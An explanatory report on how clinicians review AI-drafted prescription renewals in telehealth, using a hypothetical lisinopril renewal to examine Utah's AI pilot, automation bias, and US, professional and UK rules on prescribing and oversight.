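# Clinician review of AI-assisted prescribing in telehealth: what the rules require and what hurried approval does

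## How an online prescription is produced and where the clinician's review comes in

Telehealth is medical care at a distance. In synchronous telehealth, the patient and the clinician talk live by video or telephone. In asynchronous telehealth, the patient fills in a form or answers questions on a website, and a clinician reads the answers later and decides what to do. Either kind can end in a prescription, which the clinician sends electronically to a pharmacy.

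In AI-assisted prescribing, software takes the patient's history, recommends a drug, and enters the drug, dose and quantity before the clinician opens the case. The clinician then approves, changes or refuses the pre-filled prescription. The simplest case is a renewal, a new authorisation of a drug the patient already takes, because nobody has to make a first diagnosis or choose a treatment. Utah has signed an agreement that would reduce physician review of renewals in stages.

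### One renewal, from the form to the pharmacy

Suppose Glenn, who is 71 and takes 20 mg of lisinopril a day for high blood pressure, has no refills left and turns to an online service. In this example, the early steps of his renewal follow the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which sets out how Doctronic may use AI to renew prescriptions in Utah. The clinician's screen is taken from a Google research system.

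Glenn opens an account, proves his identity and photographs the label on his pill bottle. Image-recognition software reads the drug and dose and matches the name on the label to his. If the software cannot do this, the process stops.

Next the software queries Surescripts, a US network that collects prescription records. According to Surescripts' *Get a complete, accurate patient medication list*, the query returns the drugs the patient has bought in the past 12 months, with the prescriber, pickup date and directions for use. Purchases appear within about 24 hours. The pharmacy records include the quantity, the days' supply, the dates of writing and filling, and the number of refills originally authorised (Surescripts, 2015). These records show that Glenn collected ninety 20 mg tablets in the summer. If the software finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, the agreement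 requires it to pass the case to a clinician.

Then comes the interview. It has eight parts:

- the exact drug, dose and frequency
- the condition it treats
- whether it is working
- side effects
- other medicines and supplements
- recent illnesses and laboratory tests
- allergies
- symptoms related to the drug or the condition

Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program* (2026) adds an automated screen that uses a commercial drug database to check for interactions, allergies and contraindications (reasons a patient should not take a drug).

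The software now either recommends renewal or escalates the case to a physician, who decides. Glenn can also ask for a physician at any point. In his case, the software recommends renewal and fills in a prescription for 90 tablets of lisinopril 20 mg, one to be taken daily. Under the agreement, it may renew for 30, 60 or 90 days but may not alter the treatment.

Glenn's clinician might see a screen like the one described in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025). Ten outpatient physicians helped design it, and it was tested on simulated consultations with patient actors. It was not built for a prescribing service, but the layout fits Glenn's case well enough. The reason for the visit is at the top. The full transcript of the interview, in the patient's own words, is on the left, the software's structured note, which is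 quicker to read, is in the middle, and a draft message to the patient is on the right. The physician can edit the note and the message, then either sign off or arrange a follow-up consultation.

Once approved, the draft becomes a prescription and goes to Glenn's pharmacy under the name of a licensed prescriber, who is responsible for it. A pharmacist still handles the prescription before the patient gets the drug, and the Utah agreement requires a label so the pharmacist knows the renewal came from an AI system. But the pharmacy receives the same prescription whether the clinician spent ten minutes reading the transcript or skipped it and approved the draft.

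### Three kinds of software

"AI-assisted" covers products that work quite differently, and the reviewer's job changes with them.

The oldest design applies fixed rules to a patient's answers on a questionnaire. Shah, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Characteristics of an Emergency Department-led Asynchronous Care Platform*, describe one at Mount Sinai, a New York health system, for a short list of complaints such as urinary infections and red eye. Each answer affects which questions come next. The software highlights red flags, which for a urinary complaint include fever, flank pain, vomiting and known kidney disease. An emergency physician or physician assistant then reads the answers, decides on a plan and, if a drug is needed, chooses it from a list for that condition. Of 343 encounters, 18 were escalated to a video visit or other care. The median visit took 12 minutes. The same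 answers always raise the same flags, but the rules cannot detect a problem that the form never asks about.

Some questionnaire services also provide clinical decision support, which is software, with or without AI, that gives the clinician alerts or recommendations about a patient. The systematic review *Effectiveness and safety of asynchronous telemedicine consultations in general practice* lists Zipnosis, a US platform on which a physician responds to the patient's questionnaire with the help of a decision-support algorithm.

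Its most familiar form is the alert inside an electronic prescribing system. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) built a simulated system that follows the usual sequence. The clinician enters a drug, and if the software detects a problem, such as an interaction with another drug on the list, it displays a warning with the details. The clinician must then remove the drug or override the warning and give a reason. If the software detects no problem, it displays no warning, and the clinician can easily take this to mean that the prescription is safe.

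Language models, AI systems that read and write ordinary text, do a larger share of the work. In the system that Vedadi and colleagues tested, one model takes a general history, lists possible diagnoses, asks further questions to choose between them, and then summarises the conversation so that the patient can correct any mistakes. A second component checks each reply and removes any individual medical advice. A third writes the note, including an assessment and a plan. A physician must authorise the diagnosis and plan before the patient receives them.

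A service can combine all of these, as Doctronic does when it adds a database screen to an AI interview. For the reviewer, they differ mainly in how much is left to decide. The Mount Sinai clinician starts from answers and has to select a drug, while a clinician who opens Glenn's case starts from a finished proposal with reasons attached and can complete the task by agreeing. Such a proposal saves time when it is right, but it also lets the clinician approve it without forming a separate opinion.

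### When the review happens

A clinician can review a case before the prescription is sent, afterwards, or not at all. Utah's agreement has three stages. Under prior review, which covers the first 250 patients, a physician checks every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. Under retrospective review, which covers the next 1,000 patients, a physician checks every renewal after the software has sent it. After that, under sampled review, clinicians check 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month. In both prior and retrospective review, the physician assesses whether the decision was clinically appropriate, whether the medication history was accurate, whether the interaction screening worked, and how good the symptom assessment and reasoning were.

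A reviewer may ask the same questions before or after a prescription is sent, but only prior review can stop a bad prescription from going out. If a physician looks at Glenn's case three days after the prescription is sent and finds that he should not be taking lisinopril, someone can call him and cancel the rest, but he may already have taken three tablets. Retrospective review can still catch the mistake, shorten the harm, and lead the company to correct the software for later patients.

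Sampled review gives Glenn much weaker protection. If the sample is random, there is a 90 to 95 per cent chance that no clinician opens his case. Sampled review is mainly useful for finding mistakes that the software repeats. With a 5 per cent sample, the software would have to make the same mistake 59 times before there was a 95 per cent chance that at least one instance reached a reviewer; with a 10 per cent sample, it would have to make it 29 times. The reviewer would then have to recognise the mistake on sight. Prior review has the same limitation, because it can't stop a mistake that the physician approves without noticing.

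Escalation is separate from all three. It brings in a physician when the software detects a conflict or a danger, so it does not catch cases the software wrongly classes as routine.

### What checking this renewal would involve

In a letter objecting to the state's pilot, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) said that each refill requires reassessment so that the prescriber can adjust the dose, watch for side effects, contraindications and new interactions, and make sure the drug remains effective. The details for lisinopril come from a US label for the drug, RemedyRepack's *Lisinopril tablets, for oral use* (2026). The warning about ibuprofen and similar painkillers comes from label text on DrugCentral, an online drug database.

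| Item | What the clinician would want to establish | What the screen may lack |
|---|---|---|
| Indication | Glenn takes the drug for high blood pressure, and that reason still holds | Diagnoses that another clinic has added or revised |
| Dose | 20 mg is right for him; the usual range for high blood pressure is 20 to 40 mg once daily | A recent change for which he has not yet collected the tablets |
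| Interactions | He does not take potassium supplements, potassium-based salt substitutes, certain diuretics, or painkillers such as ibuprofen | Products he buys without a prescription |
| Kidney function | Recent blood tests show acceptable kidney function and potassium | The test results |
| New symptoms | He has no swelling of the face, lips or tongue, which can close the airway and means stopping the drug; no troublesome dizziness or cough | Anything he leaves out or the interview does not cover |
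| Whether it still works | His blood pressure is under control | Readings from his clinic |

For a younger woman the list would also include pregnancy, since lisinopril can injure or kill a developing fetus.

The gaps in the right-hand column arise mostly because a pharmacy record is a list of purchases. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) contrasts this "fill record" with the "clinical narrative" in a full health record. The full record may contain creatinine (a blood test of kidney function), blood-pressure trends, new diagnoses, allergic reactions, and notes showing that a doctor stopped or changed a drug while the old prescription still looked active.

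The record is incomplete even as a list of purchases. Surescripts acknowledged in 2015 that some pharmacies and insurers did not contribute data and that many over-the-counter products were missing. Its current page says the record includes cash purchases of prescription drugs at connected pharmacies. However, a disclaimer in *Downloaded Medication History*, from the prescribing product ScriptSure, warns that the list may omit over-the-counter, low-cost and self-paid drugs, and tells the prescriber to verify it independently.

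Kidney function is the item a careful reviewer is most likely to get wrong. The AI interview covers whether the patient has completed the appropriate laboratory tests, but Glenn can truthfully answer yes without knowing his creatinine. The memorandum describes the pilot's drug list as excluding drugs that require routine laboratory monitoring, but the list in the agreement includes lisinopril, whose label recommends periodic monitoring of both kidney function and potassium. If no results are on the screen, reading the transcript more slowly won't supply them, so the clinician has to obtain them, ask for a new test, or approve without them.

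How much this counts against the online service depends on how ordinary clinics handle renewals. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy points out in its memorandum that they often process renewals in queues, where a covering clinician approves requests with little individual review of recent tests or blood pressure. It concedes that national data on the depth of such reviews are limited, and that missing information matters most in long-term conditions. So Glenn's own clinic might check no better, though it would at least have his results on file.

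### Automation bias

A reviewer can make some errors because information is missing, and others because they rely on the software even when the evidence is on the screen. Relying on a computer's advice instead of checking for oneself is called automation bias, and it produces two kinds of error.

A commission error means following advice that is wrong. Suppose Glenn kept getting dizzy, so his doctor halved his dose to 10 mg last week. Glenn has not collected the new tablets, so the pharmacy record still shows only the 20 mg ones. He mentions the change in the interview, but the software misses it and pre-fills the prescription for 20 mg. The clinician approves it, even though the correct dose is in the transcript.

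In an omission error, the clinician misses a problem because the software did not point it out. Suppose instead that the dose is right, but Glenn has told the interviewer that he takes over-the-counter ibuprofen every day for a bad knee. The software leaves it off his medication list, and no interaction warning appears. Ibuprofen can weaken lisinopril's effect on blood pressure, and in an elderly patient the combination can damage the kidneys. A clinician who takes the missing warning to mean there is no interaction will renew the lisinopril without mentioning the ibuprofen.

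A commission error can also mean wrongly rejecting a drug. Lyell and colleagues found both kinds of error among medical students using their simulated system, and they counted a commission error when a student dropped a safe drug because of a false alert. In Glenn's case, that would mean refusing him a drug he needs. A reviewer who rejects many recommendations is therefore not necessarily checking them any better than one who approves them all.

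## What United States law requires before a telehealth prescription is issued

Each US state licenses its own clinicians and sets the conditions under which they may prescribe. Federal law adds requirements for controlled drugs, which the government restricts because of the risk of misuse or dependence, and regulates some medical software as a device. Most of these rules predate software that can interview a patient and draft a prescription, so their requirements for a clinician who reviews such software's work are partly open to interpretation.

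### Utah's requirements, step by step

Utah Code section 26B-4-704, *Scope of telehealth practice* (2023), covers nearly every step between the patient's request and the prescription. Utah suspended some of its rules for the AI pilots, but other telehealth clinicians treating patients there must still follow them.

The clinician needs an active licence in good standing and must stay within its scope. Clinicians licensed in another state may be able to use Utah Code's *Temporary license for telemedicine*.

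In the version that the State of Utah posted, the licensing rule that accompanies the statute requires the provider to verify the patient's identity and location before each encounter. The provider must also let patients choose their clinician, "to the extent possible", instead of assigning one at random. Sending each case to the next free clinician fits poorly with that requirement, although the qualifier gives companies some flexibility.

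A clinician who has never treated the patient must establish a relationship during the encounter, which includes telling the patient the clinician's licence details and credentials. Glenn, the 71-year-old renewing his lisinopril, may never see or speak to the clinician, but he is entitled to know who the clinician is.

The provider must then evaluate the patient, establishing a diagnosis and identifying underlying conditions and contraindications before prescribing. This requires obtaining the relevant clinical history, from the patient or another provider, and documenting it along with the current symptoms. Because all this must happen before the prescription is issued, Utah ordinarily requires prior review, and a physician who first opens the case three days later has missed the deadline. The section places the duty on a "provider", defined as a licensed individual, but does not stop that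 individual from using software to collect the history. However thorough the interview was, a clinician who approves Glenn's renewal without considering his kidneys has arguably not identified the contraindications.

Finally, the provider must keep a record, make it available to the patient and remain available for follow-up care. If the patient has a regular clinician, the telehealth provider must send that clinician the record or a report within two weeks, unless the patient objects. If Glenn's own doctor had just halved his dose, the report would give the doctor a chance to notice that someone had renewed the old dose, though perhaps after Glenn had taken it for two weeks.

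A telehealth provider must meet the same standards of practice as one who sees patients in person. In a dispute, the question would usually be whether the clinician met the standard of care, meaning what a reasonably careful clinician would do in the same situation. If ordinary clinics approve renewals from a queue with little individual review, as Utah's AI office believes they often do, a telehealth clinician who does the same can argue that this is normal practice. A patient's lawyer would reply that a common shortcut can still be careless, especially for a clinician who has no chart to consult.

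### Prescribing from a form alone

Utah allows asynchronous telehealth, but a provider may not diagnose, treat or prescribe "based solely on" an online questionnaire, an email message or a patient-generated medical history. A patient-generated medical history is medical data that the patient creates, records or gathers, but not a record that one clinician wrote and the patient delivered to another.

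The section does not define "online questionnaire", so a company could argue that an AI interview with follow-up questions is not one. I doubt this argument would succeed, because Glenn's answers would still be medical data that he supplied. A service that also checks pharmacy records has a better case, since it no longer relies solely on the patient. Even if it avoids the ban, the duty to identify contraindications still applies, and pharmacy records do not include kidney results.

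Utah used to be more permissive. Under its former online prescribing law (Utah Code, 2022), a practitioner could use a state-approved "branching questionnaire", in which each answer determines the next question, to diagnose a patient and then prescribe from an authorised list of drugs. The telehealth statute (Utah Code, 2020) banned prescribing from a questionnaire except under the online prescribing law or once the provider had a relationship with the patient. The current telehealth statute has neither exception.

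Health Law Advisor said H.B. 152, the bill behind the change, made asynchronous-only prescribing unlawful. That seems too broad, since the statute still lists asynchronous transfer as a form of telemedicine and bans prescribing only when it relies solely on the listed sources. The change still affects renewals. Under the 2020 wording, Glenn's own clinic could have renewed his lisinopril from an online form alone. Now it must also use something else, such as the chart it already has for him.

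Other states draw the line elsewhere:

- California is looser. Its Business and Professions Code requires an appropriate examination before a clinician prescribes, but the clinician can conduct it through a questionnaire, with no live contact, if that meets the standard of care.
- Texas allows a clinician to establish a relationship asynchronously by using relevant images or medical records, such as laboratory results and prescription histories.
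- Arkansas is stricter. A questionnaire, an email or a patient-generated history cannot establish the relationship, so a clinician who is new to the patient generally needs a live consultation or an in-person examination.

The same approval, on the same screen, could therefore be lawful in California and unlawful in Arkansas.

### Supervision of people who are not physicians

States have long let people other than physicians prescribe or renew drugs with partial supervision, and these arrangements are the closest legal precedents for reducing review of AI. In about half of the states, nurse practitioners, nurses with advanced training, can prescribe without a physician's involvement. Elsewhere, a physician must supervise or collaborate with them, and some states specify how many charts the physician must read. Physician assistants, who also diagnose and prescribe, often work under similar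 agreements.

| Arrangement | Who makes the first decision | What the physician reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Georgia, protocol agreements | Nurse practitioner | Every record with a controlled-drug prescription, at least quarterly; every record with an adverse outcome, within 30 days; 10 per cent of the rest, at least yearly |
| Tennessee, supervision rules | Nurse practitioner | At least 20 per cent of charts every 30 days, and the cases in which the nurse practitioner prescribed a controlled drug |
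| Texas, prescribing agreements | Nurse practitioner or physician assistant | A number of charts that the parties set themselves, with meetings at least monthly |
| Utah's AI agreement, final stage | Software | 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month |

In Utah's final stage, the sample is the only clinical review that most routine renewals could receive. The percentage sampled does not look unusual, but when a physician samples a nurse practitioner's work, the review is a second check on someone who has clinical training, can examine the patient and can lose a licence for careless work.

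Georgia's rule also directs the physician to the riskiest records, most of which a small random sample would miss. For AI, a state could require review of both a random sample, to find repeated mistakes, and every case in which a patient was harmed.

Clinics also let staff renew prescriptions under written protocols. California's version for registered nurses, the "standardized procedure", must specify what the nurse may do and in which circumstances, what training and level of supervision are required, and when the nurse must contact a physician immediately. It must also include a way to evaluate the nurse's competence initially and afterwards. A protocol for lisinopril might let a nurse renew the drug for a patient with a normal potassium result in the past year and send everyone else to a physician. Utah's drug list and escalation rules serve much the same purpose for software.

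Pharmacists have a narrower power. In California, a pharmacist may refill a prescription without authorisation if the prescriber is unavailable and an interruption could seriously harm the patient, but must tell the patient and, within a reasonable time, the prescriber. Florida generally limits an emergency refill to a 72-hour supply. As in retrospective review, the prescriber learns of the refill only afterwards, but the small quantity limits the harm from a mistake. Glenn would get three tablets under Florida's limit, compared with up to 90 under Utah's AI agreement.

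### Controlled drugs

Lisinopril is not a controlled drug. If Glenn wanted a stimulant or a sedative, federal law would add further conditions.

The Ryan Haight Act of 2008 generally requires a clinician to evaluate a patient in person at least once before prescribing a controlled drug over the internet. It is named after an 18-year-old who died of an overdose of Vicodin, an opioid painkiller he obtained from an online pharmacy, prescribed by a doctor who had never examined him in person. The act makes exceptions for certain kinds of telemedicine, and clinicians have relied on temporary exceptions since 2020.

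The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), which enforces the controlled-drug laws, published a permanent scheme on December 2, 2026. *Special Registrations for Telemedicine and Limited State Telemedicine Registrations* (2026) lets a qualified practitioner register to prescribe drugs in schedules III to V without evaluating the patient in person. Specialists such as psychiatrists and hospice physicians can seek an advanced registration that adds schedule II, which contains the most tightly restricted drugs with an accepted medical use. Unless exempt, practitioners also need a DEA registration for each state where they treat patients this way.

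The rule takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the temporary authority lets clinicians prescribe without the new registration through August 15, 2027. Clinicians who apply by then can keep prescribing by video while they await a decision. *Telehealth Stimulant Prescribing Survives the DEA's Final Rule* (Kuntz, 2026) gives January 1 as the date from which clinicians will need the registration. Both the registration and the temporary authority require live communication, so reading a form is not enough.

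Under the new rule, the clinician must check state monitoring databases of patients' controlled-drug prescriptions before prescribing. The check covers the patient's state, the clinician's state, states that share data with either, and any state where the clinician has reason to believe the patient could fill the prescription. Utah's telehealth statute has no comparable requirement for Glenn's kidney results. It requires the provider to obtain the "relevant clinical history" but does not name a record that the provider must open.

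DEA has also dropped, for now, a proposed registration for telemedicine platforms. The new registrations therefore belong to individual practitioners, even where a company designs the screen and runs the queue. Pharmacies must start reporting data on these prescriptions in 2028, and practitioners' reporting duty begins in 2032. The telehealth industry's main concern is access. *DEA finalizes telehealth prescribing framework for controlled substances* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that lobbyists said some provisions could make it harder for patients to get their drugs.

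### When the software is a medical device

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. Congress excluded certain clinical decision support in 2016, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exclusion. The guidance, issued in January, is not binding. To fall outside device regulation, software must meet all four of these criteria:

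1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports a health professional's decision or gives the professional recommendations.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

The fourth criterion is the closest federal law comes to describing a proper review of software advice. FDA recommends that developers identify the information their software uses and explain in plain language how they built and tested it. The output should also include relevant patient facts and flag missing or unexpected data. Glenn's screen, for instance, should show that the software has no recent potassium or creatinine result. One of FDA's examples is a program that ranks depression treatments. It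 counts as a device even though the clinician has plenty of time, because it does not provide the full studies or identify those that best match the patient.

A pre-filled prescription also raises a question under the third criterion, because it offers one answer instead of a list of options. FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that makes a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Its examples include software that recommends a specific antibiotic for a clinician to consider. A pre-filled renewal might qualify for the same reason, if the clinician actually makes the decision.

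The guidance only partly addresses time. Software for urgent decisions fails the fourth criterion because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the recommendation. FDA links this lack of time to automation bias, which it expects to increase when people cannot consider other information. A clinician with 200 renewals to clear in a morning could also lack time, but the criterion concerns the software's intended use, and renewing a blood-pressure drug is not urgent. In its examples of acceptable software, the agency assumes that the professional will have "sufficient time and training" but does not specify how many minutes are enough. A developer could meet the criterion with a well-designed screen that a telehealth company then gives its clinicians 20 seconds to read.

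FDA states that software is a device if it supports or gives recommendations to patients rather than professionals. Researchers writing for Penn LDI, a health-policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, concluded that Utah's system for renewing prescriptions without a clinician meets the agency's definition of a device. Doctronic's executives regard their AI as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026).

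The FDA has so far left the matter to Utah. In January it declined to comment on the programme and called the issue outside its purview, according to *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* in Becker's Hospital Review. Lowell Schiller, a former FDA chief counsel, suggested that the agency might defer to the states, as it has on medical marijuana, or step in later. By July it had authorised no AI chatbots, and The Philadelphia Inquirer described its approach as hands-off. That approach is hard to reconcile with the guidance, but an agency can decline to enforce a rule without giving up the power to enforce it.

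In August, FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, which produces text or other content, and invited comments. The paper proposes to assess risk by how independently a device acts and how serious an error would be. By that measure, the same renewal software would pose more risk once physicians stopped checking its decisions in advance. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce welcomed this way of assessing risk in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). The agency is also considering whether to require some devices to demonstrate competence in their clinical tasks, according to PYMNTS's *FDA Weighs Clinician-Style Tests for Generative AI Medical Devices* (2026). Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers question the agency's authority over devices that do a doctor's job.

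### Proposals to let software prescribe

A bill in Congress, H.R. 238, the *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), would add AI to the "practitioners" who can prescribe under federal drug law. The state concerned would have to authorise the software, and the FDA would have to approve, clear or authorise it.

Representative David Schweikert introduced the bill in January 2025. ABC News' *Bill Would Allow AI to Prescribe Drugs* (2025) reports that the bill does not specify which drugs or settings it covers, or whether a physician would have to review the software's decisions. Schweikert argues that technology can save time and money and help clinicians keep up with growing medical knowledge. Stephan Fihn, a physician at the University of Washington, called the proposal premature because it does not distinguish between low-risk and high-risk drugs.

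A similar bill from 2023 never left committee. This one is still in committee, according to *Healthy Technology Act of 2025*, a page on the bill-tracking site PolicySoup. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both houses pass it first. Even if it became law, a service like Doctronic's would still need the FDA's permission to operate legally.

Idaho House Bill 945 and Iowa HSB 766 would license AI systems to diagnose or prescribe without human supervision and would require audits, according to PYMNTS's *States Move to License AI Doctors as the FDA Steps Back*. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Texas and Wyoming are waiving rules for AI, and that many of the state bills follow a template from the Cicero Institute, a think tank that favours the technology. The institute's health-policy director attributes opposition mainly to health workers' economic fears.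 Alan Smith, chair of Utah's medical licensing board, gives a clinical reason: patients' histories have often changed when he sees them again after six months.

### Laws that require a clinician to review AI output

Other state laws take the opposite approach and make human review a condition of using AI. Texas Senate Bill 1188, passed in 2025, comes closest to covering prescribing. It applies to practitioners who use AI for diagnostic purposes, including treatment recommendations based on the patient's medical record. They must tell patients that they use AI and review all records created with it, in line with the state medical board's standards for medical records. If Glenn lived in Texas, a clinician who signed the software's note without reading it would have trouble showing compliance.

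Illinois passed a narrower law the same year that requires a licensed professional to review and approve any psychotherapy treatment plan or therapeutic recommendation that AI generates. A 2024 California law gives health facilities and practices an incentive to review AI-generated messages. If they use generative AI to write to patients about clinical matters, they must include a disclaimer unless a licensed clinician has read and reviewed the message. A hurried clinician could therefore remove the disclaimer by approving the message after a glance, which would leave the patient less protected than if the disclaimer had stayed.

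The Texas and Illinois laws require review, while California's lets a provider use the disclaimer instead. None of the three defines how thorough the review must be, so a regulator or court would have to judge that by professional standards and the facts of the case.

### Who is liable for a bad prescription

The named prescriber is the obvious defendant in a malpractice case. The patient generally has to prove that the clinician owed a duty of care, fell below the standard of care, and caused harm by doing so. Utah's telehealth statute has no exception for a clinician who followed software advice.

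The strength of the case depends on what the clinician could have known. If Glenn told the interviewer that his doctor had halved his dose, and the clinician approved the old dose, the lapse is easy to show from the transcript. If the problem was a kidney result that never appeared on the screen, Glenn's lawyer would have to show that a reasonably careful clinician would have looked for it.

The developer's share of responsibility is less certain. *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery*, an analysis of the Utah pilot by the law firm Sheppard Mullin, concludes that the rules on malpractice involving AI are not yet settled and suggests that the pilot's contractual malpractice cover for AI decisions could influence later regulators and courts. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider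 groups want the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices. The groups argue that the makers are best placed to evaluate them. That argument is reasonable when the software has a hidden fault, but less persuasive when the clinician failed to read a correct dose shown on the screen.

Liability also gives clinicians little incentive to check routine renewals. A lawsuit requires an injured patient, and most renewals are appropriate, so a clinician could approve hundreds without reading them before a patient was seriously harmed.

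### No minimum time and no maximum caseload

None of the prescribing rules described above sets a minimum time for reviewing a case or a maximum number of cases per clinician. Georgia and Tennessee specify the share of charts to review, but not how long to spend on each. Texas generally limits a physician to supervising seven full-time nurse practitioners or physician assistants, but does not limit how many patients those seven can treat.

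US law limits the workload for another kind of repetitive medical checking, the screening of slides for abnormal cells, as in a cervical smear test. Federal laboratory rules allow a person to examine no more than 100 slides in 24 hours, over no less than eight hours, which at the limit averages 4.8 minutes a slide. This limit is an absolute maximum, and the rules prohibit laboratories from using it as a performance target.

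Without a similar limit, a telehealth company can set its own pace. A clinician who approves 60 renewals an hour averages one minute on each, and none of these rules makes that unlawful in itself. A licensing board would have to show that the clinician failed to do something specific for a particular patient, such as identify a contraindication. The speed would be useful evidence, but the board would have to obtain the time records, then persuade experts that nobody could have done the work in a minute.

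A fixed minimum review time would be easier to enforce, but it would be crude, because a stable patient with a full chart may need little time while one with kidney disease and six other drugs may need a phone call. Clinicians could also meet the minimum by leaving the case open while they did something else. A daily cap on cases would be harder to evade this way, although a company could still fill it with difficult cases.

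## Professional standards and the rules of other countries

US prescribing laws mostly leave the depth of a review to the standard of care, so the profession's own expectations matter. A licensing board deciding whether a clinician checked Glenn's renewal properly could consult guidance from the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), whose members license and discipline doctors, or the policies of the American Medical Association (AMA), a national doctors' organisation. Britain, Australia, India, China and the European Union approach the question differently, and some of their rules are much more specific than the American ones.

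### FSMB: a reason for every approval

The main US statement on doctors' use of AI is FSMB's *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024). FSMB (2024) announced in May that delegates from the country's 70 state medical and osteopathic boards had adopted it. According to an analysis on JD Supra, the statement is not binding, but those boards are the agencies with authority over doctors who use AI.

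Under the statement, a doctor who chooses to use AI accepts responsibility for responding properly to its recommendations. A doctor who follows a recommendation should be prepared to give a rationale, and following it without a rationale may fall below the standard of care "no matter how positive the outcome may be". This goes further than malpractice law, which requires that the patient was injured. A board could fault a clinician who approved Glenn's lisinopril only because the software proposed it, even if the drug was right for him.

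The statement requires doctors to record how they used the AI's output. A doctor who departs from the software's advice should also document the reason and be ready to defend it if the patient does badly. Agreeing is less work for a hurried clinician because it doesn't require written reasons.

Some software is too complex for anyone to trace how it reached a recommendation. FSMB would still allow it if the doctor can offer a reasonable interpretation of how the recommendation arose and explain why following it meets the standard of care. Glenn's clinician could do this by explaining that the dose matched the pharmacy record, Glenn reported no symptoms and his kidney results were acceptable, without having to explain how a language model works. If nobody had seen the kidney results, the explanation would be incomplete.

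Three other duties in the statement bear on the approval step:

- The doctor must be able to explain the diagnosis and treatment options independently, because an AI-generated list of risks and benefits does not amount to informed consent.
- The doctor should tell patients when and how AI is used in their care, and get their consent beforehand.
- The doctor must check that records created with AI are accurate. Inadequate records were the basis for 6 per cent of boards' disciplinary actions from 2015 to 2019.

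FSMB's separate 2022 telemedicine policy covers the information a doctor needs. Its requirements for doctors before prescribing closely match those in Utah's statute, including the duty to identify contraindications. The policy allows asynchronous care that meets the standard of care, but not prescriptions based solely on an online questionnaire. Neither document sets a minimum time or a maximum caseload.

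The AI statement is still on FSMB's list of official policies, but it may soon change. FSMB has announced a working group that will reassess the statement and draft recommendations or model guidelines (*Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup*, 2026). The group will focus on AI that performs clinical functions with little or no direct supervision. It will also examine doctors' oversight responsibilities, documentation, and telemedicine companies that sell directly to patients, so it could take up hurried approval.

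### The AMA: a physician in the loop

The AMA's main AI policy, reprinted in *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (Tyroch, 2026), requires "specified qualified human intervention points" in clinical decisions that AI influences. With few exceptions, a qualified human should be able to intervene or override the software. The AMA defines a qualified human as a licensed physician who could provide the same service without AI. This excludes nurse practitioners, although many states let them prescribe independently. The definition is also a useful test of competence, since a physician who could not manage Glenn's blood pressure without AI should not approve software that manages it.

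Under the policy, the greater the potential harm, the earlier in the care plan the physician should exercise judgement. With a pre-filled prescription, the physician does so only at the end. This may be acceptable for a stable patient on lisinopril, but for a first prescription of a riskier drug, the policy suggests that the physician should assess the patient before seeing the software's proposal.

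Under the policy, AI may not generate records or other content on a physician's behalf without the physician's consent and "final review". This seems to cover pre-filled prescriptions, but the policy does not define a final review. Its only workload standard is that AI should avoid adding to clinicians' burden and should fit their workflow. A screen that lets a clinician approve 60 cases an hour could arguably meet that standard.

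The American Medical Association (AMA) and the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) differ on who is responsible when AI causes harm. The FSMB holds the physician ultimately responsible for the use of AI and accountable for any resulting harm. The AMA wants developers of autonomous systems to accept liability for system failures and misdiagnoses. It also argues that physicians should not be liable for a technology's performance if they neither knew nor had reason to know of concerns about its quality or safety. The AMA represents physicians, who would otherwise bear the liability, and its position gives them less reason to look for faults.

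In June 2026, AMA delegates directed the association to seek laws on autonomous and semiautonomous AI, including AI that prescribes. Henry (2026) explains in *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* that such tools would have to work at the treating physician's direction, respect continuity of care and have auditable data demonstrating safety and efficacy. Working at a physician's direction is a weaker condition than having a physician review each case. Glenn's own doctor could direct software to renew lisinopril for every stable patient and never open the individual requests. A physician at an online service who has never met Glenn would find it harder to claim to be his treating physician.

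The AMA's later statements kept to the same line:

- In August it released a framework that insists doctors remain central to patient care, according to Owens (2026), in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*.
- In October it published a framework for agentic AI, meaning AI that carries out tasks with some independence. Such systems must earn clinical authority through evidence, according to *AMA: Agentic AI must earn clinical authority through evidence* (Bruce, 2026).
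- In November it took the position that AI cannot hold a physician's licence, in AMA's *Who can be licensed as a physician?*

The October framework allows software to gain more authority than a rule requiring a human in every case would. The American College of Physicians (ACP), which represents specialists in internal medicine, similarly says in its *Quick Look* that predictive AI should complement physicians' decisions, not replace them.

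### Britain's rules for online pharmacies

UK law lets only certain professionals prescribe, so software cannot be the prescriber. The General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates doctors, holds them responsible for every prescription they sign, including repeats of a drug that a colleague started. Its prescribing guidance requires doctors to have adequate knowledge of the patient's health before prescribing. When reviewing a repeat medicine, the doctor should confirm that the patient takes it as directed and check that it is still needed, effective and tolerated. Glenn's interview covers all of this, but the doctor still has to read his answers to make these checks.

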